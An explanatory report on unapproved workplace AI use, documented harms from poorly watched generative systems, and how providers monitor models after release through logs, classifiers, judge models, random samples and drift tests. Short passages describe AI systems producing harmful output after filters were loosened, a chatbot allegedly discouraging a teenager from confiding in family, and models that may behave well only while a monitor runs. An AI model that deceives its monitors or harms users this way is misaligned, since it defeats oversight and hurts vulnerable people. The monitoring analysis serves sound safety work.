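Open but unapproved use is common. Several of the Australian operators chose to monitor public AI tools instead of blocking them, partly to learn what staff needed. In the PagerDuty survey, 53% of those who had used AI against company policy received informal feedback or guidance as a result, and 48% faced formal consequences such as a warning. These groups may overlap, so someone had noticed at least 53% of the rule-breakers, and at most 47% of them, or about 31% of all AI users in the sample, had received neither response.

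That is less than half the headline figure of 66%. It still isn't an estimate of unmonitored use, because a worker who received one warning may have gone unnoticed at other times. The surveys also leave out approved systems whose output nobody checks.

### Why workers use unapproved tools

Workers often say approved tools are worse or missing. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of company-approved tools. Ricoh, which sells office equipment and IT services, found that 45% of workers use unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026), 53% cited the extra work and friction that approved tools create.

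The Australian interviews explain some of the delay in providing better tools. Several operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years, and some of their databases date from the 1980s. Approved tools also cost money, while staff can open a free chatbot immediately. By the time one operator had written its policies, people were already using ChatGPT, and they kept using it. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who use AI said they used free public tools, compared with 42% who used tools from their employer.

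Unclear rules are another reason. Gillespie and colleagues found that 56% of employees who use AI had done so without knowing whether it was allowed. Only 41% of employees reported a policy or guidance on generative AI use, and another 6% reported a ban. In the Studio Graphene survey, 37% of UK businesses had not told staff how they expected them to use AI, according to Onrec's *Rise of ‘Shadow AI’ sparks security and compliance concerns among UK businesses*.

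Clearer rules may not be enough, however. In the Melbourne survey, the kind of conduct that breaks policies, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). This does not show that bans cause misconduct, because employees without a policy have none to break, and some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already misusing the tools.

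Some workers hide their AI use because they expect a bad reaction. When PagerDuty asked AI users why they would hide it, 33% cited scrutiny from managers, 30% restrictive policies and 29% uncertainty about whether AI was allowed, while 29% said they would not hide it. Of all respondents, 39% would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, and 81% believed that leaders were subject to different rules or treatment.

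Pressure seems to matter too, though the evidence is weaker. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Strain at work was associated with careless or inappropriate use (r = 0.31), but the correlation is modest and does not show which causes the other. Some Australian leaders thought that executives' enthusiasm for AI had led staff to believe they could experiment freely.

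The sources disagree about how well staff understand the risks. The Australian leaders mostly blamed data exposures on well-meaning staff who did not know what counted as sensitive, but 77% of employees in TrustedTech's survey accepted that unapproved AI carries security or privacy risks, according to TechCentral.ie. These accounts could both be right, since someone can know that a chatbot is risky in general and still not recognise a particular spreadsheet as confidential. Ignorance does not explain why 28% of senior decision-makers told TrustedTech they would keep using unapproved AI despite a ban and possible disciplinary action.

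### Approved systems that nobody measures

There is no good estimate of how many approved generative systems go unmeasured after launch. Workshops by Rao and colleagues show that organisations find this monitoring difficult, but not how many neglect it. Gallup found that 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI. This gives some idea of how widespread approved systems are, but not of whether anyone checks their answers.

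Worker surveys are unlikely to fill the gap. Most employees do not know whether someone in another department samples a chatbot's output, and they may not know that a system contains AI at all. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that workers report only the AI tools they are aware of, so its data exclude AI in background processes.

Approval can also be out of date. One Australian leader described staff using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Other leaders complained that vendors were switching on AI features in software the organisation already used. An employer could count these systems as approved, although its original assessment did not cover the new use or the AI feature.

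If nobody measures a system, only its users can check it. Gillespie and colleagues found that only about half of employees who use AI regularly engage critically with it, for example by verifying its output. Two-thirds had at some point relied on output without evaluating it.

A proper estimate would require a random sample of organisations and a list of every generative system each one runs, including features that vendors have added. For each system, researchers would ask when someone last measured the quality of its output, what the result was and who had the authority to act on it. They would also need to see the records, because a manager who assumes that another team checks the output would report in good faith that it is monitored. The estimate would probably still be too low, since organisations with poor inventories would leave systems off the list.

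## What harm has followed from use that nobody was watching?

The documented harms from poorly monitored generative AI include leaked company data, invented court rulings, sexualised images of real people and, according to lawsuits, deaths. In some cases nobody was checking the system's output, while in others a company could see the problem but acted late or not at all. These cases do not show how common such harm is, because harm reaches the public record only if someone notices it.

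### Confidential data passed to outside tools

The best-known early case is from Samsung's semiconductor division, which allowed staff to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Korean media reported that within about three weeks employees had pasted in source code twice and a transcript of an internal meeting once. Monitoring detected the leaks quickly, but only after the text was on OpenAI's servers, and Samsung could not get it back. In May the company banned generative AI tools on its devices. This was not shadow AI, because the division had approved the tool.

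Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of a recent English case in which a police officer investigating grievous bodily harm uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot. The officer asked for a victim personal statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned the practice, and the force removed the officer from frontline duty.

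It is unclear whether the force had approved Copilot for such work. If it had, the upload may not have broken any data rules, and software that detects unapproved tools would not have flagged it. The more serious problem was that a statement meant to be in a victim's own words had been written to a police officer's instructions. A supervisor could have caught that only by comparing the statement with the interviews.

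In records from company devices, source code was the type of data that employees most often submitted to unauthorised AI systems, followed by images and structured data, according to Sentra (2026), a data-security company discussing Verizon's latest breach figures. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations that data-loss software recorded. These figures cover uploads and don't measure whether the data was later misused.

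The Australian infrastructure operators from the previous section reported no major incident, although nearly all of them had shadow AI. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that staff mostly used chatbots interactively, with a person taking any action that followed, and found no sign of shadow AI in safety-critical systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers also point out that shadow AI leaves gaps in the records an investigator would need. If an engineer drafts a maintenance procedure in a private chatbot and the procedure later causes a fault, investigators will find the procedure but probably not the chat, so the operator may record the fault as ordinary human error.

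### IBM's breach studies

The most quoted figures on the cost of shadow AI come from IBM, which sells security products and sponsors a yearly study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. One organisation in five reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure whether they had had one. Where shadow AI was widespread, the average breach cost $4.74 million, which was $670,000 more than the $4.07 million average where there was little or none.

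Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 20% is not a share of all companies. Without a comparison group that had no breach, the study also cannot show that shadow AI makes a breach more likely. IBM describes the 20% as organisations that suffered a breach because of shadow AI, but the printed survey question was whether the organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI", which is broader. Of the organisations that had, only 44% said the incident compromised data.

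The $670,000 figure comes from comparing organisations by how much shadow AI they had, whether or not it played a part in the breach. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, only about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches.

The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an article in a legal technology publication, gives the new shadow AI figures:

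| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Difference from the overall average | $0.19 million | $0.40 million |

The share of organisations more than doubled, but it is hard to know why. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so a different mix of companies could explain some of the increase. Security teams may also have become more alert to shadow AI after two years of headlines about it. The meaning of the 43% figure is also slightly uncertain, since Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents and ComplexDiscovery describes it as a share of the sample.

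The cost difference could come from a shortage of security staff rather than from shadow AI. In the 2025 study, organisations with a serious shortage had average breach costs of $5.22 million, compared with $3.65 million for the rest. An organisation short of security staff will probably be slow to contain a breach and bad at stopping employees from using unapproved tools. Shadow AI would then be associated with expensive breaches even if it added nothing to their cost.

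Geography could have a similar effect. US organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample and had average costs of $10.22 million, which implies an average of about $3.7 million for the rest. If the US share were ten percentage points higher in the group with widespread shadow AI than in the other group, that alone would produce a gap of about $650,000, nearly all of the published difference. IBM looks at each cost factor in isolation, so its comparison does not adjust for an organisation's country, size or security quality.

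The causation could also be reversed, because an expensive breach brings in investigators, who search the network for weeks and find AI tools that nobody knew about. A company with a cheap breach may never look, and so will report little shadow AI.

IBM acknowledges most of these limits. It says that its sample is not statistical, that margins of error cannot be applied, and that omitted variables might explain the results to an unknown extent. There is still reason to think shadow AI does some damage. Incidents involving it exposed customers' personal data more often than breaches in general (65% against 53%) and took about six days longer to identify and contain. A company would plausibly be slower to trace data when it did not know where the data had gone. But neither the $670,000 nor the $200,000 is a good estimate of what an employer would save by eliminating shadow AI.

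### False output passed on as fact

Courts provide the best records of this kind of harm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed rulings, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

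*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, the latest exact count, which was reported by Vaquill AI (2026), a seller of legal data. The total tripled in a little over nine months.

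Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, Vaquill AI counted 885 in which the party represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. A law firm can require a second person to check every brief, but when someone sues a landlord alone with the help of a chatbot, only the judge and the other side will check the citations, after the filing.

Missing checks are clearer in cases involving lawyers, who had a professional duty to verify what they filed and, by 2025, plenty of public warning. US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by early October. The database does not identify the AI tool in most of the entries (466 of 587), but the tools it does identify include some that companies sell specifically to lawyers. A firm that bans ChatGPT and approves a specialist product has therefore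 not solved the problem.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 cases, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

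A user may rely on AI output without having decided to consult a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. An employer's list of approved AI tools would be unlikely to include a search engine. Only a rule that someone opens every cited case would have helped.

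Lawyers can check for fake citations for free. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that other errors need other checks. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point. To find out whether a later court overturned it, they need a citator, a tool that tracks how courts have treated a decision. And only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a brief has conceded a good argument.

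The database therefore mostly records the errors that are easiest to prove and probably misses many subtler ones, which can look like ordinary weak legal work. Court filings, unlike most business reports, are also read by an opponent who is paid to find mistakes.

In mid-2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of an IT system that applies penalties to people on welfare. By luck, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. The tool ran under the department's own licence, so a search for unapproved AI tools would not have flagged it. Neither Deloitte nor the department had checked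 the references carefully enough, if at all, before publication.

### Harmful output at scale

A single change to a public chatbot can affect many people within hours. In July 2025 xAI released an update that relaxed the safety filters on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users soon shared examples of Grok producing antisemitic language and praising Adolf Hitler, according to Stanford HAI. xAI removed the content and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies.

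xAI ran both the model and the service, so it was in a better position to see the output than almost any other provider. The alarm nevertheless seems to have come from users. Critics argued that weakening the filters had made the result predictable, and they have a good case: a few hundred hostile requests before the update would probably have revealed the problem. Monitoring after release could at best have shortened the episode.

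The second Grok case lasted much longer. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and announced wider restrictions several days later. By then, regulators in several countries had become involved.

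The 3 million figure is an extrapolation and depends on what the group classed as sexualised, but even a figure ten times smaller would be a serious failure. It would be hard to blame that failure on a lack of information, because the images were on X's own platform. Victims and journalists complained about them for days, and the company was slow to act.

Fraud is harder for a provider to detect. After the US retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers put up copies of its website, took customers' payments and sent nothing. Stanford HAI cites experts who say AI tools let criminals clone a site in minutes and produce dozens of versions. A request for code for an online fabric shop looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a shopkeeper. A provider might become suspicious if one account built twenty nearly identical shops, but a scammer can avoid suspicion by using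 several accounts or an open-weight model.

### Vulnerable users

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI in a California court. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful help. It also alleges that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

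These are one side's claims. OpenAI denied responsibility and replied that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures. But if the complaint is right about the flags, OpenAI could have seen the danger, because its software scored the messages as they arrived, and it did not do enough in response. It is less clear what it should have done, since warning a family or the police would also intrude on the user's privacy.

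The software also scored messages one at a time, but the danger described in the complaint built up over months. A 2025 study of the companion app Replika, described by Stanford HAI, points to the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues analysed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts shared by users and found six categories of harm, including verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and privacy violations. Some users went along with harmful behaviour because they trusted the chatbot. Excerpts that users choose to share are not typical conversations, so the study does not show how often these harms occur. It does suggest that a filter for toxic words will miss some of them. For example, "you can always talk to me instead" is harmless in most conversations but becomes harmful when a lonely teenager reads it every night for three months.

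The INTIMA benchmark tests for this kind of behaviour with 368 prompts. Researchers class each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies include those that agree with users when the model should not and those that draw users away from other relationships. Reinforcing replies were more common than boundary-setting ones in all the tests that Stanford HAI summarise, which covered Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. These models are no longer current, and a reply that reinforces companionship does not necessarily harm anyone. The balance between the two types varied by provider, which suggests that it is partly a design choice that a provider could measure before release.

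### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Two public collections try to record AI harms of all kinds. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, accepts cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission to decide whether AI was involved enough for it to qualify. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

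The OECD monitor thus finds more than ten times as many incidents per month as the human-edited records, mostly because the methods differ. Stanford HAI considers the human-edited records better in quality, but they take longer to produce and lean towards English-language media and prominent events. The automated monitor covers more countries, but each case gets less scrutiny. It also depends on what newspapers choose to cover. Heavy coverage of the Grok images may have contributed to its peak, which came in the same month.

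Both collections cover unmonitored use least well, so neither is likely to include the harm that this report's insurer might do. If a chatbot's faulty summary leads a claims handler to underpay a claimant by £600, the claimant may never find out. If she does, she will complain to the insurer rather than to a journalist.

A rate of harm needs a denominator, the total amount of use. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

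recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

The databases count only recorded incidents, and that count depends on the amount of use, the harm per use and the chance that a harm is recorded. The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 could therefore mean that harm per use rose or fell. If use doubled and the chance of recording stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only 20%, with the same chance of recording, harm per use rose by 29%. If use doubled and closer press attention raised the chance of recording from 1% to 1.5%, harm per use fell by almost half.

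The court database has the same limitation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases known in January could be called a drop in the ocean of US litigation. The comparison is accurate but not very informative, because most US lawsuits may have involved no AI and many invented citations may have gone unnoticed. Vaquill AI points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

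Surveys can estimate what share of organisations have had AI incidents. In one by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database grew by more than half. But among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%. The survey counts only incidents that the organisations knew about.

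Random checks would measure the rate better. Researchers could draw 2,000 court filings from one year at random, look up every citation and count the filings that cite at least one source that does not exist. Repeating this each year would show whether the problem was growing faster than litigation. The count would include some human errors, so the researchers would want a sample from before 2022 for comparison. Most other workplaces have no public archive to sample from, so only the organisation, or someone it gives access to, can do the counting.

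## How can a provider monitor a generative model after release?

A provider that runs its own model has a large archive of real requests and answers, which most outsiders lack. It can run automatic checks on every conversation, have people read a random sample, and compare the results from week to week. When a harm is rare, most of the alarms from automatic checks are false. Human reading is more reliable, but it covers only a tiny share of use and finds rare harms mostly by luck. A provider therefore needs both, along with someone who has the authority to act on the results.

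Results from before release can't replace monitoring the model afterward. The results in OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-5.5, a document about the model's safety, come from offline evaluations unless the card states otherwise.

### What NIST learned from practitioners

The fullest account of the field is still NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026. The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly by giving the abstracts to three language models. In April and May 2025 it held a workshop for 33 federal experts, another for 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 participants, who criticised the draft. (The publication gives the total as "over 250", but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into the six categories listed earlier, and the team did the same with excerpts from its collection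 of papers, which had grown to 87.

The table gives an invented example of a measurement for each category, next to a difficulty that the participants or the papers described.

| Category | What a chatbot provider might measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of sampled answers that are wrong | Few reliable right answers to compare with; drift is hard to detect |
| Operations | Response times and outages | Logs lie scattered across many systems |
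| Human factors | How often users open the sources behind an answer | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
| Security | Successful attempts to get round the safety rules | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Breaches of the terms of service | Many organisations do not track them |
| Large-scale effects | Users' wellbeing over a year | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

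Workshop participants talked relatively more about human factors, while the papers focused more on security. Both gave less attention to operations and compliance. These proportions partly reflect whom NIST invited and which papers it selected, so they are weak evidence of where the real problems are.

The technical complaints are more informative. Participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and many did not know which metrics to use. They mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of measuring whatever is easy to measure. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Organisations also face problems of cost, staffing and incentives that better statistics would not solve.

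A newer review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), found a similar lack of tested methods. It covered 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI into practice in working machine-learning systems. Many propose designs or prototypes, and fewer evaluate them under realistic conditions. The reviewers initially agreed poorly about which full papers qualified (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and resolved the conflicts by discussion, so another team might have selected a different set.

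### What to record

Monitoring starts with a log of the model's exchanges. A useful record includes the request, the output, the time and the exact version of the model. It also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before the user's request), any documents the system retrieved, any actions it took with tools, and the scores from automatic checks. Without version numbers, an engineer who finds a dangerous answer cannot tell whether a later update fixed the problem.

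How much log data a provider may keep depends partly on privacy, and the provider has no logs when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Even a provider that records everything may struggle to reconstruct what happened. When an agent books a flight, the model might run on one server and the browser on another, while a separate company handles the payment. Each keeps its own log, with its own clock. A shared request number helps match the logs, but the provider has to build it into every component before anything goes wrong. According to Rao and colleagues, no log can capture the state of every agent in a large group at the same instant, because messages take time to travel.

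The provider also needs to know which requests come from the same person. This is difficult when a business builds the model into its own product, because the provider may see only the business's account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets business customers send an identifier for each of their users and advises them to hash it first. Hashing turns a name or number into a code that stays the same for each user but is hard to reverse. If a customer chooses not to send identifiers, one person who makes 500 attempts to obtain malicious code looks the same to the provider as 500 people who each ask once.

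Even a provider with complete logs would see only part of some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models for different stages of an operation. For example, a provider whose model helped translate fake news articles may never see the request that produced them.

### Automatic classifiers

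A classifier is a program that sorts requests or outputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless. A classifier that reads requests can act before the model answers, but it must predict what the answer would contain. One that reads outputs can assess the actual answer, but it must run fast enough to interrupt it.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how one provider uses classifiers. They are Claude models that the company has either given special instructions or trained further for the task. Several run at once during a conversation, each to detect a particular kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer entirely. Because the classifiers process trillions of tokens (words or word fragments), they have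 to use little computing power.

To detect images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic compares a hash of each uploaded image with databases of known material. This finds only images that someone has already identified, so the company also uses a classifier to detect new ones. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them and the classifier for 2,018, so a provider that relied on hash matching alone would have missed many of the new images.

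Most other harms have no database of known examples, and classifiers for them face the base-rate problem. When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The provider receives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the classifier's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is only about 0.9%.

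precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

If each alarm takes five minutes to read, the whole set takes about 840 hours. The usual remedy is a slower and more careful check that examines only the flagged conversations. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | – |
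| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the careful check | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

Staff can read the remaining alarms in about 24 hours, but the system as a whole now misses 14 or 15 harmful conversations instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so the careful check is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the classifier has already flagged it. That assumption will often be too optimistic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. Both checks may mistake a novelist's draft of a murder for a real plan. If the careful check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, precision would be only about 4%.

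Improving the classifier itself is hard. To reach 30% precision on its own while still catching 95 harmful conversations, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% instead of 1%. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 13,500 harmless test conversations with no false flags. An easier option is to use the classifier where harm is more common. If one in 100 conversations from accounts with earlier violations were harmful, about half of the classifier's alarms on those accounts would be correct.

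A classifier's test results can differ from its performance on real traffic. Anthropic developed a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. On several hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas harmful conversations are rare in real traffic. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of those 80 is compatible with a false positive rate of more than 3%.

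When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A further step summarised the flagged conversations and reviewed them together, and it correctly identified these as harmless because it had context that the classifier lacked. That extra context makes its errors more likely to be independent of the classifier's than those of a second, similar classifier would be. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic, but it gives a detection rate only for the artificial prompts.

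### A second model as judge

The careful check is often another language model that follows written instructions to reach a verdict. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that OpenAI added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" to its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. The monitor detects prompts about chemical and biological threats and instructs the models to withhold dangerous advice.

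A judge model can also grade ordinary answers for accuracy or tone, at a volume that no human team could match. But it makes mistakes, and its raw results can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge marks 5% of answers as faulty. To interpret that figure, the provider has people grade some of the same answers, and learns that the judge detects 80% of faulty answers and wrongly marks 3% of sound ones. The provider can then correct the estimate:

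true failure rate = (share marked faulty − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

This gives (5% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or about 2.6%, roughly half the raw figure. The correction is sensitive to small errors. If the judge's false positive rate is really 4%, the true failure rate is only 1.3%. The provider therefore needs a fairly large set of human grades, and has to collect new ones whenever the judge or the monitored model changes. This correction is one answer to the uncertainty Rao and colleagues recorded among participants about how human labelling and judge models should work together.

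Human graders are also useful because a judge model may share the weaknesses of the model it grades. Two models with similar training data could both accept the same popular myth as fact. The judge would then make most of its errors on the answers where the provider most needs help.

Deception would be a more serious difficulty, because a model that detects a monitor might behave well only while the monitor is running. Rao and colleagues list this among the barriers to security monitoring. The problem may be growing. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

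### Human review and random samples

Human reviewers decide the difficult cases that automatic systems pass on. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that people review ChatGPT conversations involving threats of serious harm to others. Reviewers also check the automatic systems themselves. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older policy statement, states that the company's enforcement team regularly audits its classifiers.

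Reviewers can measure a classifier's precision by reading the conversations it flags. To learn what it missed, they also need to read a random sample of all outputs.

If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. For any reasonably large sample with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

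The 0.1% limit holds only if the reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. An invented court ruling, for example, will seem real to a reviewer who doesn't look it up. The provider can measure how often reviewers miss failures by adding outputs with known faults to the sample and counting how many they catch.

The sample must also resemble the use it is meant to represent. Three thousand outputs from 100 long conversations contain less information than 3,000 from separate ones, because failures tend to cluster within a conversation. A sample from March is weak evidence about an update in April. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says of the company's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

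Rare but important topics need their own samples, as the insurer's Polish-speaking customers did. Suppose 2% of outputs concern medicine. If reviewers read 1,500 medical outputs and 1,500 others instead of 3,000 drawn from all outputs, the limit for medical answers would fall from about 5% to 0.2%. To estimate the overall rate, they would then have to weight the two groups by their actual shares of all outputs.

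Even a well-designed sample is nearly useless for finding very rare harms. In the base-rate example, the classifier missed five harmful conversations among the nearly 990,000 it did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about 450,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For harms this rare, the provider learns more by planting test cases, as Anthropic's testers unknowingly did with the nuclear classifier. But planted cases only test whether the system catches harms the testers thought of.

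### Reports from users

Users sometimes notice failures that nobody thought to test for, as they did with Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company relies mainly on user reports and its own detection systems to monitor the services covered by that law.

Reports are a good way to discover a new kind of failure but a poor measure of how common it is. According to papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, people may not report a problem if the reporting process is burdensome or they do not know it exists. Some failures are also unlikely to produce any reports. Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets a convincing one has no reason to complain, and the people who later receive it usually can't tell which model wrote it.

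A provider can learn more from a user's report by searching its logs for similar cases. If a user reports that the model gave a dangerous dose for a children's medicine, staff can search for other questions about that medicine and grade a sample of the answers to measure how often the model makes this error. Without the search, staff may correct one answer without learning that the model has given the same dose 600 times.

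### Tests for drift

Drift is hard to notice because the system keeps running. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's performance can fall while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use remain normal.

Changes in requests are the easiest to detect. The provider can track the mix of topics and languages, the length of requests, and the share that the model refuses. A jump in any of these shows that something has changed, such as thousands of students returning from their holidays, but not that answers have become worse. To know whether quality has fallen, the provider needs correct answers to compare with, and according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, these are often late, expensive or unavailable.

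A provider can run a fixed set of questions with known answers every day and grade a fresh random sample of real outputs each week. If scores fall on both, the likely cause is the model or the software around it. If scores fall only on the real outputs, users have probably started to ask for something different, or the facts have changed since somebody wrote the answer key.

The provider also has to decide how large a change deserves investigation. Suppose it grades 1,000 random outputs a week and an average of 20, or 2%, have always been faulty. Chance alone will produce some weeks with 25. If the provider investigates whenever it finds 29 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the true failure rate then rises to 3%, it has about a 60% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. A threshold of 34 will almost never produce a false alarm,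 but it gives the provider only about a 25% chance of detecting the same rise in any given week. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm an extra week of faulty answers would do. For a medical assistant, two wasted investigations a year seem acceptable in exchange for earlier detection.

Monitoring can also change the data it measures. When a provider blocks a type of request, some users give up and others rephrase, so the next week's requests look different. NIST's participants asked how faster intervention affects the measurement of drift. A provider can partly solve this problem by recording the date of every intervention next to the weekly results, so that an analyst does not mistake the effect of a new filter for a change in what people want.

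### Action against accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, one account might request 4,000 angry comments about a local election, each in the voice of a different resident. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare their findings with outside reports. Depending on the severity of the misuse, the company may warn the user or close the account.

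The number of accounts Anthropic bans has varied widely. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Later editions of *System Trust and Reporting* give 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

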